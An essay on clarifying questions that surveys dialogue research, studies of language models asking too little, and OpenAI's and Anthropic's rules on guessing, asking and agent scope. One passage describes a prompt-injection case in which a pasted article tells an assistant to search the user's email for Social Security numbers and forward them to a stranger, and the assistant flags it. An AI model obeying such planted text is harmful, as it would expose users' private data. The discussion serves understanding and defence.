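A person who only half understands a request usually shows it right away, before anyone acts on the mistake. Asking "The fifth of which month?" takes a second and can prevent someone from buying a ticket for the wrong date. People who want assistants to ask more questions often start from this habit. They see a request as a first attempt that the hearer helps to complete, so an assistant that never asks leaves the user to complete it alone.

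Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that contributing to a conversation requires the speaker and hearer to jointly come to believe that the hearer has understood well enough for what they are doing, beyond the speaker uttering the right sentence at the right time. Grounding is the work the speaker and hearer do to establish this belief. Whatever they ground joins their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and can build on.

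Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, analyse a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara is unsure of the last few words and says, "have a car?" Alan says "yeah", and she answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had only presented his question when he finished his sentence. He succeeded in asking it once Barbara accepted it, which she did by starting to answer.

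According to Clark and Brennan, speakers look for positive signs that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or continued attention, rather than taking silence as proof. What the hearer does next is often the best sign. In a Marx Brothers joke they quote, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. She sees at once that he has misunderstood and asks where he lives.

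People want more evidence of understanding when a mistake would matter more. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the phone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, although people don't do this with gossip. In another of their examples, an expert telling a novice how to assemble a pump describes a part, waits for "okay", and then says where to put it. An agent following this practice would read back the date before buying a non-refundable ticket, but would suggest a restaurant without checking.

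### Sharing the work of being clear

Under Grice's maxims, speakers should be brief, clear and informative enough. Clark and Brennan objected that speakers often can't do this, because they talk under time pressure, make slips, and may know too little about the hearer to judge what will be clear. In one experiment, a speaker had to identify an abstract figure for a partner and called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with the rising tone of a question. The speaker did not know whether the description would do, and used the tone to invite the partner to say whether it did or to suggest a better one.

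Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, concluded from such conversations that two people try to minimise their joint effort, meaning the work both do between the start of a contribution and the moment both accept it. Under this principle of least collaborative effort, a speaker may sensibly say something incomplete and let the hearer ask, if that takes less total work than planning a perfect sentence.

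Asking can work better than relying on users to write better requests, because the assistant is in a better position to see what it is missing. To write a complete request, a user must foresee everything the assistant might need to know. One short question may save them from writing a paragraph.

Davies (2006) found some evidence against the principle. The study tested its predictions about dialogue on conversations in which people worked on a task, and a rival principle, that each person minimises their own effort, predicted them better. If Davies is right, people leave requests vague because it is easier for them, whether or not it makes less work overall, and they may not welcome a question that gives some of that work back to them.

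### Where understanding can fail

Clark later divided understanding into four levels. *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues* (Rodríguez and Schlangen, 2004) uses these levels to classify the questions people ask when understanding fails. At a ticket window, a failure at each level might look like this.

1. Attending: the clerk is counting change and doesn't notice what the traveller is doing. "Sorry, are you talking to me?"
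2. Hearing: the clerk notices that the traveller spoke but doesn't catch the words. "Pardon?"
3. Understanding the meaning: the clerk hears "the evening train", but there are two of them. "Which one?"
4. Accepting the proposal: the traveller asks for two tickets for the same journey in the same name. The clerk understands the words but can't see the point of them, or isn't ready to go along. "Why do you need two?"

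In dialogue research, a clarification request is any turn that signals trouble at one of these levels. The term includes "Pardon?" and a customer's question about something the travel agent has just said, as well as the questions an assistant might ask about what a user wants.

### How often people ask

Three studies of recorded speech counted clarification requests in ways that allow a comparison.

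| Study | Conversations | Turns | Requests | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purver and colleagues | British English, mostly everyday talk | about 10,600 | 418 | 3.9% |
| Rodríguez and Schlangen | German pairs building a model plane | 3,962 | 230 | 5.8% |
| Rieser and Moore | Phone calls to a travel agent | 2,098 | 98 | 4.6% |

In *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, Purver, Ginzburg and Healey studied the British National Corpus, a large collection of English that includes ten million words of transcribed dialogue. They took a stretch of 200 turns from each of 59 transcripts, about 150,000 words in all. Just under 3% of the sentences were clarification requests, or just under 4% without settings such as lessons and business meetings. The table gives the share of turns instead, which comes from Rieser and Moore's comparison of all three collections in *Implications for Generating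 Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues* (2005).

Rodríguez and Schlangen studied 22 conversations in which one person told another how to build the plane. Rieser and Moore studied 31 calls in which an experienced agent booked real trips for members of a university speech group. Rieser and Moore concluded that people ask more often when they have a task to complete. The plane-building figure supports this, but the difference between the travel calls and everyday conversation was not statistically significant.

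The larger difference was in how often people responded to clarification requests. In everyday talk, 17% got no response, compared with 9% in the plane-building and 6% in the travel calls. People with a task also asked sooner. About 95% of the builders' requests concerned the utterance immediately before, compared with about 84% in everyday talk. Rieser and Moore advised designers to make dialogue systems ask at once too.

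People ask for clarification in many languages, not only English and German. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble and gave the speaker a chance to fix it, or one every 1.4 minutes. In every language, people rarely went five minutes without one. The rate can't go in the table because they didn't report it as a share of turns.

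### What a clarification request looks like

Suppose a traveller says, "I want to go to Montreal on Monday." Purver and colleagues' scheme covers the following replies, each listed with the share of clarification requests in their sample that took that form.

| Form | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stock word or phrase | "Pardon?" or "What?" | 31% |
| Echoed fragment | "Montreal?" | 29% |
| Separate question | "What do you mean by Monday?" | 14% |
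| Bare question word | "Where?" | 13% |
| Whole sentence echoed | "You want to go to Montreal on Monday?" | 5% |
| Ending supplied for an unfinished sentence | "...on Monday?" | 4% |
| Sentence echoed with a question word | "You want to go where?" | 4% |
| Echo that stops before the missing word | "You want to go to...?" | 0.5% |

Rieser and Moore found this scheme too coarse for programming a travel system. If a customer asks for a flight on Monday, the agent can say "Monday?", "Which Monday?", "Monday the first?" or "The first of May?" The scheme treats all four as echoed fragments, but "Which Monday?" asks the customer to supply the date, while "The first of May?" offers a date to confirm.

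### Why the form does not settle the function

People can use the same words to ask for quite different help. Purver and colleagues found that nearly all clarification requests had one of four functions, and the clerk's "Montreal?" illustrates them.

- It may check the message: are you telling me that you want to go to Montreal? This was the function of 47% of all requests.
- It may check the words: did you say "Montreal"? (35%)
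- It may ask what a word refers to: which station do you mean by "Montreal"? (15%)
- It may suggest a slip: did you mean to say Montreal, when you have just been talking about Ottawa? (2%)

The form of a clarifying question is a strong hint to its function. In the sample, people used about four in five stock phrases such as "Pardon?" to check the words, and most echoed fragments to check the message. But fragments served all four functions, so a listener who relied on form alone would sometimes give the wrong kind of help.

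A program can make a worse mistake by not recognising a request for clarification at all. Purver and colleagues imagined a system that asks a caller, "Would you like to travel via Paris or Amsterdam?" The caller says "Paris?" A good system might reply that the Paris route is quicker and the Amsterdam route cheaper, but a poor one would take "Paris?" as the caller's choice, promise to post the ticket and say goodbye.

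Even researchers with a transcript can disagree about what a clarification request was for. In one British conversation, George mentions spunyarn. Someone asks, "Spunyarn?" and George says, "Spunyarn, yes." The other person then asks what spunyarn is, and George explains that it is a kind of tarred rope. Purver and colleagues took this to mean that George had misread the first request, which had been about the meaning. Rodríguez and Schlangen thought it just as likely that the person first wanted to check the word and then wanted to know what it meant. They pointed out that researchers who judge a request by its reply are recording the interpretation the two speakers settled on, which may not be what the asker had in mind.

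Tone of voice helps listeners tell whether someone is unsure what was said or unsure what it refers to. Among the plane-builders, 23 of 24 clarification requests that clearly concerned hearing ended on a rising tone, while 42 of 50 that asked what a noun phrase referred to ended on a falling one. The builders also tended to repeat a phrase exactly when they were unsure they had heard it, and to reword it when they were unsure which object it meant. A typed "Montreal?" has no tone, so an assistant that writes its questions has to state what it is unsure about.

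### Why people offer a guess

People working on a task often ask the other person to confirm their best guess. In one of the travel calls a customer says, "I'll be returning on Thursday the fifth," and the agent asks, "The fifth of February?" The agent could have asked which month, but already had a good idea. Rieser and Moore found that 73% of the clarification requests in these calls asked for confirmation of a guess, and only 20% asked for a repetition. Of the plane-builders' requests, 62% asked for confirmation. In everyday talk the figures were closer, at 47% for confirmation and 40% for repetition.

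A guess is easy for the speaker to answer. Nearly two thirds of the clarification requests in the travel conversations got a yes or a no. A guess also shows how much the asker has understood, so the speaker can see what to correct if it is wrong. After "What?", the speaker has to work out what went wrong and may have to repeat everything. Rieser and Moore described the strategy as cautious but efficient, because the agents checked things they already had strong grounds to believe, in very few words.

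Dingemanse and colleagues sorted requests for clarification into open ones such as "Huh?", questions about one part such as "Who?", and guesses such as "She had a boy?" In all 12 languages, people preferred the most specific kind they could use. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the chance of an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% if there was noise while the other person was speaking. If a first attempt failed, the next one was usually more specific.

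A specific request takes the asker more effort than an open one, since open requests averaged about 4 characters in transcription and guesses 13. But it gets a shorter answer, and a request and its answer together were on average about as long as the turn that caused the trouble. Dingemanse and colleagues took this as a sign of altruism, since a selfish listener would always say "Huh?" and leave the rest to the speaker. A less generous explanation, closer to Davies's result, is that the listener also wants the answer, and a good guess may be the fastest way to get it.

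Rieser and Moore cite an experiment by Gabriel Skantze that suggests users of spoken systems like this approach too. When a system had trouble recognizing what people said, they were more satisfied if it asked a question about the task that would help confirm its guess than if it said it had not understood.

A person asked a yes-or-no question may say yes without thinking. A customer who is busy looking for their credit card may agree to the fifth of February when they mean March. Asking which month they want avoids this, because they have to name one.

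### Language models beside people

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with human experts at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections in which one person was helping, teaching or persuading another online. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and machine messages.

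They distinguished clarifications from follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the listener has already understood. One test is to put "OK" in front of the question. "OK, are you happy about the new job?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up, but "OK, do you mean your old job?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarification.

| Role | Clarifications, people | Clarifications, GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 |
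|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional supporter | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English teacher | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Persuader | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

The model also asked at different moments. Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On when to clarify, the model and the human experts scored almost exactly 0, whereas people scored 0.48 with one another in the emotional-support conversations. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask when necessary raised its follow-ups there to 42% of messages, well above the human rate, and its clarifications to 1.2%. The clarifications still did not come where a person would have made them. So the model could ask more on instruction, but it did not get better at knowing when. (Shaikh and colleagues also found signs that part of the cause lies in how developers train models on people's preferences.)

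These conversations were between people, and the model only inserted single messages. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations between people and language models. It draws on 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, it includes 490 from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the part of an automated assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns.

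| | Chats with a language model | Chats with a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants' turns that overanswer | 45% | 5% |

The best-known result of this study is that language models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. The humans in that comparison were the models' own users, who asked in 6% of their turns, against 2% for the models. People who played the assistant also asked in 2% of their turns, so the comparison does not show that a person in the assistant's place would have asked more. Users may also have asked often because the models' answers were long or confusing, in which case their rate is little guide to how anyone should respond to an unclear request.

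MultiWOZ is also an imperfect standard, because its conversations cover different topics from those in WildChat. A request for a hotel in a given price range needs less clarification than "write me a resume". Shaikh and colleagues warned that such differences make direct comparison difficult.

The labels are also uncertain. Three of the researchers checked them by labelling 30 conversations by hand, but only seven of the 108 messages were clarifications. The researchers had at first often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. A rate as small as 2% could easily be wrong by a percentage point.

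The models and the people playing assistants differed far more in what they did instead of asking. The models overanswered nine times as often. The models' users spent about 23% of their turns correcting the assistant or rewording their own requests, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. Among WildChat users with several sessions, about one session in ten restarted something the user had tried in the previous half hour.

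Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In WildChat, 12% of first turns showed a user dealing with a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance of another on the next turn was 30%. A question at the start might prevent some of these misunderstandings. But some tasks may be hard for the model and lead to repeated corrections whatever the assistant asks.

### A benchmark built from users' reactions

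Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS to see whether models ask when they should. They trained a small language model to predict from a user's message what the user would do in the next turn, without seeing the assistant's reply. On RIFTS, the assistant should ask a clarifying question if the user is likely to correct it or ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question if the user is likely to build on its reply, and otherwise ask nothing.

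The seven models tested chose the right kind of response for about 23% of the 578 test messages, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time on messages that needed no clarifying question, but only about 2% of the time on all the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall at 27%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, got 25%. These models are now several generations old.

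Some of the messages in RIFTS clearly call for a question. One user wrote only "I need to remove a heart", which could refer to surgery, a drawing or a symbol in some text. But RIFTS also requires a question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", so an assistant that listed the usual causes would score nothing, even though many people would think that a perfectly good answer.

The right answers in RIFTS come from a model that scored only 0.61 at predicting what users would do, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shaikh and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only messages where the model's prediction was correct and its confidence was highest. Still, what a user did after one reply from an OpenAI model is weak evidence of what an ideal assistant would have done. No people took the test, so nobody knows how a careful human assistant would score.

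The same caution applies to the remedy they tried. They used a forecaster of the same kind to decide when to instruct Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to ask. Llama's score rose to 54%, about twice that of the best unaided model, which shows that a small model will ask when told to. But some of the gain may come from using similar forecasters to choose both the moments to ask and the right answers.

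### From conversation to chat

Some of the questions in the spoken collections have no counterpart in chat, because nobody mishears a typed message. That weakens the common argument that assistants should ask more because people ask often in conversation. When Schlangen and Fernández, in *Speaking through a noisy channel*, blotted out about a tenth of one speaker's signal with noise, people made more of the requests they use when they haven't heard. In Rieser and Moore's travel calls, 31% of requests came from mishearing and another 4% from doubt about whether anyone was on the line. Without those, the share of turns that are requests falls from 4.6% to about 3%. Among the plane-builders, where 12% of requests concerned hearing, it falls from 5.8% to about 5%.

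Other requests arose because the speakers shared a workspace. More than a quarter of the plane-builders' requests were about what a word such as "there" referred to. Such requests will be less common in a chat about a cover letter, but they may be needed when someone uploads a photograph or asks a coding agent to fix "this function".

Mishearing doesn't fully explain why people clarify more often than language models do. In the 2023 comparison, teachers typing in a chatroom clarified about six times as often as GPT-3.5, though they were teaching learners of English, whose messages may have needed more clarifying than most. Even these teachers clarified in fewer than four messages out of a hundred. None of these studies found people asking all the time, so an assistant that opened every reply with a question would behave quite unlike a person.

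A more serious obstacle to the inference is that asking takes more time and effort in writing than in speech. A travel agent on the phone hears "yes" within a second or so. In writing, the user has to read the question and type a reply, and may have gone to do something else. Clark and Brennan argued that people establish that they understand each other in whatever way takes the least joint effort in the medium they are using. Where changing speakers takes a lot of effort, as in email, they try to do more within each turn. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, likewise writes that people say more in an email or a letter before they check that the other person has understood.

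Written questions may also go unanswered. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users often start to clear up a misunderstanding but often do not finish. A coding agent that stops to ask a question may also get no answer if the programmer isn't watching.

The theory that defenders of asking rely on does not support asking a question in every medium. Under it, an assistant could save its small questions and ask several at once, or write an answer that covers two readings, if this took the user less time than a separate exchange. But a 45% rate of overanswering saves joint effort only if users find the extra text useful, and the frequent corrections in the same chats suggest that they often do not.

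Grounding theory also allows the assistant to just answer, since an answer shows how it has understood the request. This works if the misunderstanding is visible, as Chico's was. A user who asks for the Giants roster and gets baseball players instead of football players will see the problem immediately. But the administrator wasn't told that the count of failures left out students who never came to class, and would take the number as evidence of having been understood. A travel agent in the same position would ask, "Including the no-shows?"

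## The case for a stated guess, and the rules AI developers have written

The program that counted failed students could have added a note to its count, such as "not counting students who never attended". The administrator would not have had to answer a question first, and could have objected if they wanted those students included. Some people think assistants should usually state a guess like this, and ask only if a mistake would be serious or the request is too open for any guess to be useful.

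The main reason to state a guess instead of asking is that a good guess saves the user a message. Suppose four in five people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean Rochester, New York, and the fifth means the one in Minnesota. If the assistant asks which city they mean, all five have to send another message. If it guesses New York and says so, only the fifth person does, though that person gets a list of the wrong colleges first.

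By stating an assumption, the assistant also points out a choice the person may not have noticed. The administrator, for example, may never have considered whether absentees count as failures. Like the travel agent's "The fifth of February?", a definite guess is easy to correct, but when it states an assumption, the assistant doesn't wait for a reply.

### From asking to taking a stab

OpenAI has moved towards this view. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, it told the assistant to ask clarifying questions "rather than guessing" when a user's request was markedly unclear. It also told the assistant to lean against asking when its reply would go to a program instead of a person.

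By October 2025 OpenAI (2025) had made guessing the default. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task was too ambiguous or difficult, the assistant should typically "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what information would help it do better. Both versions allow questions about very unclear requests, so the change mostly affects somewhat unclear ones, where the assistant can make a fair guess but could easily be wrong.

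Under the 2025 rule, the assistant should first try to fill the gap from the conversation, the user's files or the web, and ask only if it is still unsure. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, which rules out many trivial questions. It should then weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. OpenAI gives no formula for this, although decision theory has one. If the assistant does ask, it should also start on preliminary work where it can.

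### Five unclear requests

OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample requests and the replies it wants.

| Request | Reply OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| A user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. | List those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester. |
| A user asks who is on the Giants' roster. | Ask which team or cover them all, unless memory shows which team the user follows. |
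| A user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. | Ask about the tone and any special memories. |
| A developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript. | Translate it without asking. |
| A user wants a business trip to London booked. | Set out the plan and its limits, and ask for approval once. |

The first two requests are both ambiguous, and it isn't obvious why only one gets a guess. OpenAI objects to a reply that simply lists the San Francisco baseball team because the assistant guessed "without any context", but the assistant has no context for Rochester either. The most likely explanation is that most people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the city in New York, while "the Giants" could easily be the baseball team, the New York football team or, in Japan, the Yomiuri Giants.

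The rejected reply about the Giants also names the team, so a football fan would see the mistake at once. OpenAI still counts it as a violation. In OpenAI's view, then, the guess has to be good as well as visible.

If the assistant remembers that the user follows the San Francisco Giants, it can give that team's roster without asking which Giants the user means. But the user may have become interested in football since, or may be asking for a friend. In October 2026 OpenAI added a section on remembered context to the Model Spec. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, models should weigh the benefit of using a memory against the risk that it is out of date or misread. They should also distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit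 instruction of equal or higher authority.

The request for a Valentine's card leaves out personal details, and OpenAI's reason for asking is that a completely generic card would not help the user much. The assistant can't look up how the couple met or whether the husband likes jokes. But the case for asking is weaker here than with the Giants roster because, as with the wedding speech, a draft may help more than a question about tone. The assistant could write a solemn card and a funny one and ask about memories in the same reply.

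The developer's request is also ambiguous, since JavaScript can run in a web browser or on a server, and code that reads a file may need to differ between the two. But the developer asked for only valid code and may be feeding the output into another program, where a question would cause an error. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant translates the code for Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript outside a browser, and says so in a comment at the top. The comment doesn't stop the code from working, and a programmer who reads it will see the assumption.

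Sometimes the assistant can avoid both guessing and asking. If a user wants to know what to ask their nurse before a procedure, OpenAI wants the reply to say "your nurse" and not "her", so that it doesn't assume the nurse is a woman. If a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, though, careful wording can't make up for the unreadable label, and a wrong guess could be dangerous. The assistant should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medication, rather than guess that it is ibuprofen.

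### Agreeing on what an agent may do

In the London example, the user gives the dates, the departure airport and the area for the hotel, and tells the assistant to "book everything" through a saved travel account. OpenAI wants the assistant to reply with a short list before it books anything, even though the request sounds like permission to start. The list includes an assumed preference for non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for all the reservations, none of which the user mentioned. The assistant states its assumptions, as it does for Rochester, but waits for a yes because it would be spending the user's money.

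The list sets the scope of the task. OpenAI added its rule on scope in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* compared the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed statement of work. The scope should settle which intermediate goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The assistant has to stay within that scope, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. If it finds a much better flight for $4,200, it has to ask.

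The user should have to approve the scope only once, because OpenAI worried that people who must confirm every trivial step would get used to confirming everything. A user who has clicked "yes" to the flight, the hotel, the seat and the airport transfer may not read the fifth request. The scope must also include a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user agrees to a new one. Any agents it passes work to must keep to the same limits.

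Within the scope, the assistant should keep side effects small and reversible. OpenAI's example is a user who wants to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the preferred reply, the assistant shows the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and archives the promotional emails so that the user can get them back. Archiving is a useful guess because it does nearly everything the user wanted and does little harm if the assistant has picked the wrong emails.

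Some requests need checking even though their wording is clear. The user may have left out a "not", or pasted text without reading it closely. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a summary of an article on productivity, but the pasted article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should draft the summary, point out the instruction and ask whether the user meant it.

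It is harder to say when an agent may act without asking. OpenAI's 2025 rule is that the assistant should announce actions that are logically necessary for the request, without pausing for approval, and ask before taking actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. But in OpenAI's example, the assistant asks before buying a plane ticket, even though the ticket is necessary for a trip to London. So the assistant also has to consider how much money is at stake and how many details it has filled in itself.

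### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. In the 2025 version, the rule about guessing and asking was a guideline, the weakest level, which a user or developer could override implicitly. This fits the company's advice to developers who want agents that rarely ask. The rules on scope and side effects had root-level authority, which no user or developer could override.

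The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is built around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI placed the new section on context under this value, to explain how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz's comparison of the versions, the model should try to cover every reading of an ambiguous request. It should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

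Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. He regretted this, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already permit. OpenAI kept a related root-level rule that the model must treat its side effects as real, even if it seems to be in a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

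KIberblick reports that under the new version, a model facing something unclear, sensitive or expensive should disclose its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In the example it cites, an agent pays a user's invoices automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details, even though the user's standing instruction covers it. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

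### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

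Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, though it doesn't have to fix them. This resembles overanswering, except that the programmer decides what to do about the extra bugs. Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

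Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question and keep working, or make its choices clear and reversible. Claude should be more cautious just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree on most of the substance and differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference may have widened in 2026. OpenAI's sample replies let a user check whether a model followed the rule on Rochester. Anthropic's phrase "genuine ambiguity" leaves more to Claude's judgement, so it would be harder to show that Claude had got such a case wrong.

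### Products that ask

Developers also build these checks into their products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and offer a few possible answers. The user can pick one, which takes less effort than writing a reply, or type something else. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code, proposes a plan, and changes files only after the user approves it.

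A plan shows the user the assistant's assumptions before the work begins. This suits large jobs, where a wrong guess at the start could spoil everything after it. Research tools have similar checks for the same reason. OpenAI's deep research feature in ChatGPT was designed to ask a few questions before starting a search that could take half an hour, and Google's version in Gemini showed users a research plan they could edit.

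Some products let the user intervene after the model has started working. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it said the model could show a plan at the start of its reasoning so that users could redirect it as it worked. This avoids a wait for approval, but it only helps users who are watching.

OpenAI has added a stricter check for payments. Its *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, a feature launched in November 2026 that lets an agent buy things for a user. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.

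A question tool helps only if the model detects its own uncertainty. The Wallet check happens regardless of the model's confidence, so it can also catch high-confidence mistakes. But a user who sees the right hotel and a reasonable price may still approve a booking for the wrong weekend.

### Whether users notice the guess

A stated assumption helps only if the user reads it. In OpenAI's Rochester example, the reply opens by naming New York, so someone who meant the one in Minnesota will probably notice. The offer to cover a different Rochester comes after the list, where a hurried reader may not see it. Someone who uses the translated code without opening the file won't see the comment about Node.js.

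Long tasks make this worse. If an agent lists every guess it made while building a program, the important one may be hard to find among choices about file names and colours. If it lists only the important guesses, it could misjudge which those are. Asking one question avoids this problem, because the user has to look at it before the work can go on.

A stated guess also helps only if the user can tell when it is wrong. Most people know which Rochester they mean, but someone who isn't a programmer may have no idea whether their code should run on Node.js. An agent may act before the user can correct its guess. It needs to say "I assumed you meant the Saturday flight" before it buys the ticket, while the user can still correct it without losing money.

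### Whether the models follow the rules

A developer's written rule describes how the developer wants its models to behave, and the models may not always follow it. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Model Spec is partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how well six of the company's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in it. GPT-5 Thinking rated each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rules.

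| Model | Replies that followed the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These scores are weak evidence of how well models handle unclear requests. They combine results on rules about everything from honesty to style, with fewer than three conversations per point on average. Guo and Wolfe also compared the models on each main section of the Spec, but a section contains many rules besides the one on clarifying questions. They warned against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such cases arise. The highest-scoring model was also the judge, although people had checked the marking instructions against replies they had labelled themselves.

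Outside researchers have found similar overall rates. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to write test cases from developers' published rules and to judge the replies of 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 constitution, so it tested Claude against earlier rules.

The test cases may also be easier than real requests. Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday situations, and Mowshowitz complained that many of OpenAI's new examples in the 2026 Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. An agent that pays invoices should ask about changed bank details, but it is less clear what it should do if an invoice is 15% higher than last month's. Guo and Wolfe's published tests also cover only text conversations. OpenAI measures agents'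 behaviour with separate internal tests, so the 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking does not show how often an agent would confirm the budget before booking the trip to London.

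## The case for weighing the value of a question against its cost

Whether an agent should ask or act when an invoice is 15% higher than last month's depends on how likely the higher bill is to be correct, how much the user would lose if it isn't, and how much a question would bother them. A general preference for asking or for acting can't settle this. Some researchers treat every unclear request as this kind of calculation, which can favour asking in one case and acting in the next.

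### Asking only if the reply would change

Joshi and colleagues assumed that the adviser in their example knew why the student wanted to drop a course. Van Beek and Cohen's 1991 paper *Resolving Plan Ambiguity for Cooperative Response Generation* pointed out that a single question seldom reveals the reason behind it. A student who asks "Can I drop numerical analysis?" may have any of several plans. Van Beek and Cohen's program kept all of them as possibilities and checked each for a fault.

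| What the student may want | Fault in the plan |
|---|---|
| To avoid failing | It won't work, because the record will show a withdrawal while failing. |
| To avoid a dull professor | Switching to another section would be better. |
| To resolve a timetable clash | Switching to another section would be better. |

If every plan has the same fault, or no plan has one, the program replies without asking. Here the faults differ, so it groups the plans by fault and asks about the smaller group: "Are you trying to avoid failing the course?" If the student says yes, the program gives the warning about the record. If the student says no, it replies that they can drop the course, but that switching sections would deal better with a dull professor or a scheduling clash. It doesn't ask which of those two problems the student has, because the advice is the same for both.

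If the student instead asks about switching sections, the program has no reason to ask anything, because the student's motive doesn't affect whether the other section has room.

Van Beek and Cohen's other example is a cook who is making marinara sauce and asks whether red wine is a good choice. The sauce could go on spaghetti, fettuccine or chicken, and red suits all three, so an expert can say yes without asking which dish it is. If the expert knows that the dinner guest is a vegetarian, chicken becomes a problem, and the expert should ask whether the cook is making a meat dish.

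Other programs of the time picked the most likely plan and corrected mistakes afterwards. Van Beek and Cohen thought this was harder on users than asking them a question. A user can easily answer a yes-or-no question, but to notice a wrong guess they must work out from the reply which plan the program had assumed, and they may not notice at all.

Van Beek, Cohen and Schmidt (1993), in *From plan critiquing to clarification dialogue for cooperative response generation*, described a prototype for course advice. A year later, in *A Framework for Soliciting Clarification from Users During Plan Recognition*, Cohen, Schmidt and van Beek looked for ways to ask fewer questions. In one example, a student asks whether to enrol in a computing course, and 40 plans are possible. With their basic method, the system asks about the degree, then the area of science, then the department. One question is enough,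 however, because the course is a good choice under only two of the plans, and both involve majoring in computing science. The researchers had not yet tried these dialogues on users.

The rule is attractive because the program can apply it without probabilities, but the rule treats every difference between plans alike. The expert must ask about the vegetarian guest whether half of all cooks put marinara on chicken or only one in a thousand does.

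### Horvitz and LookOut

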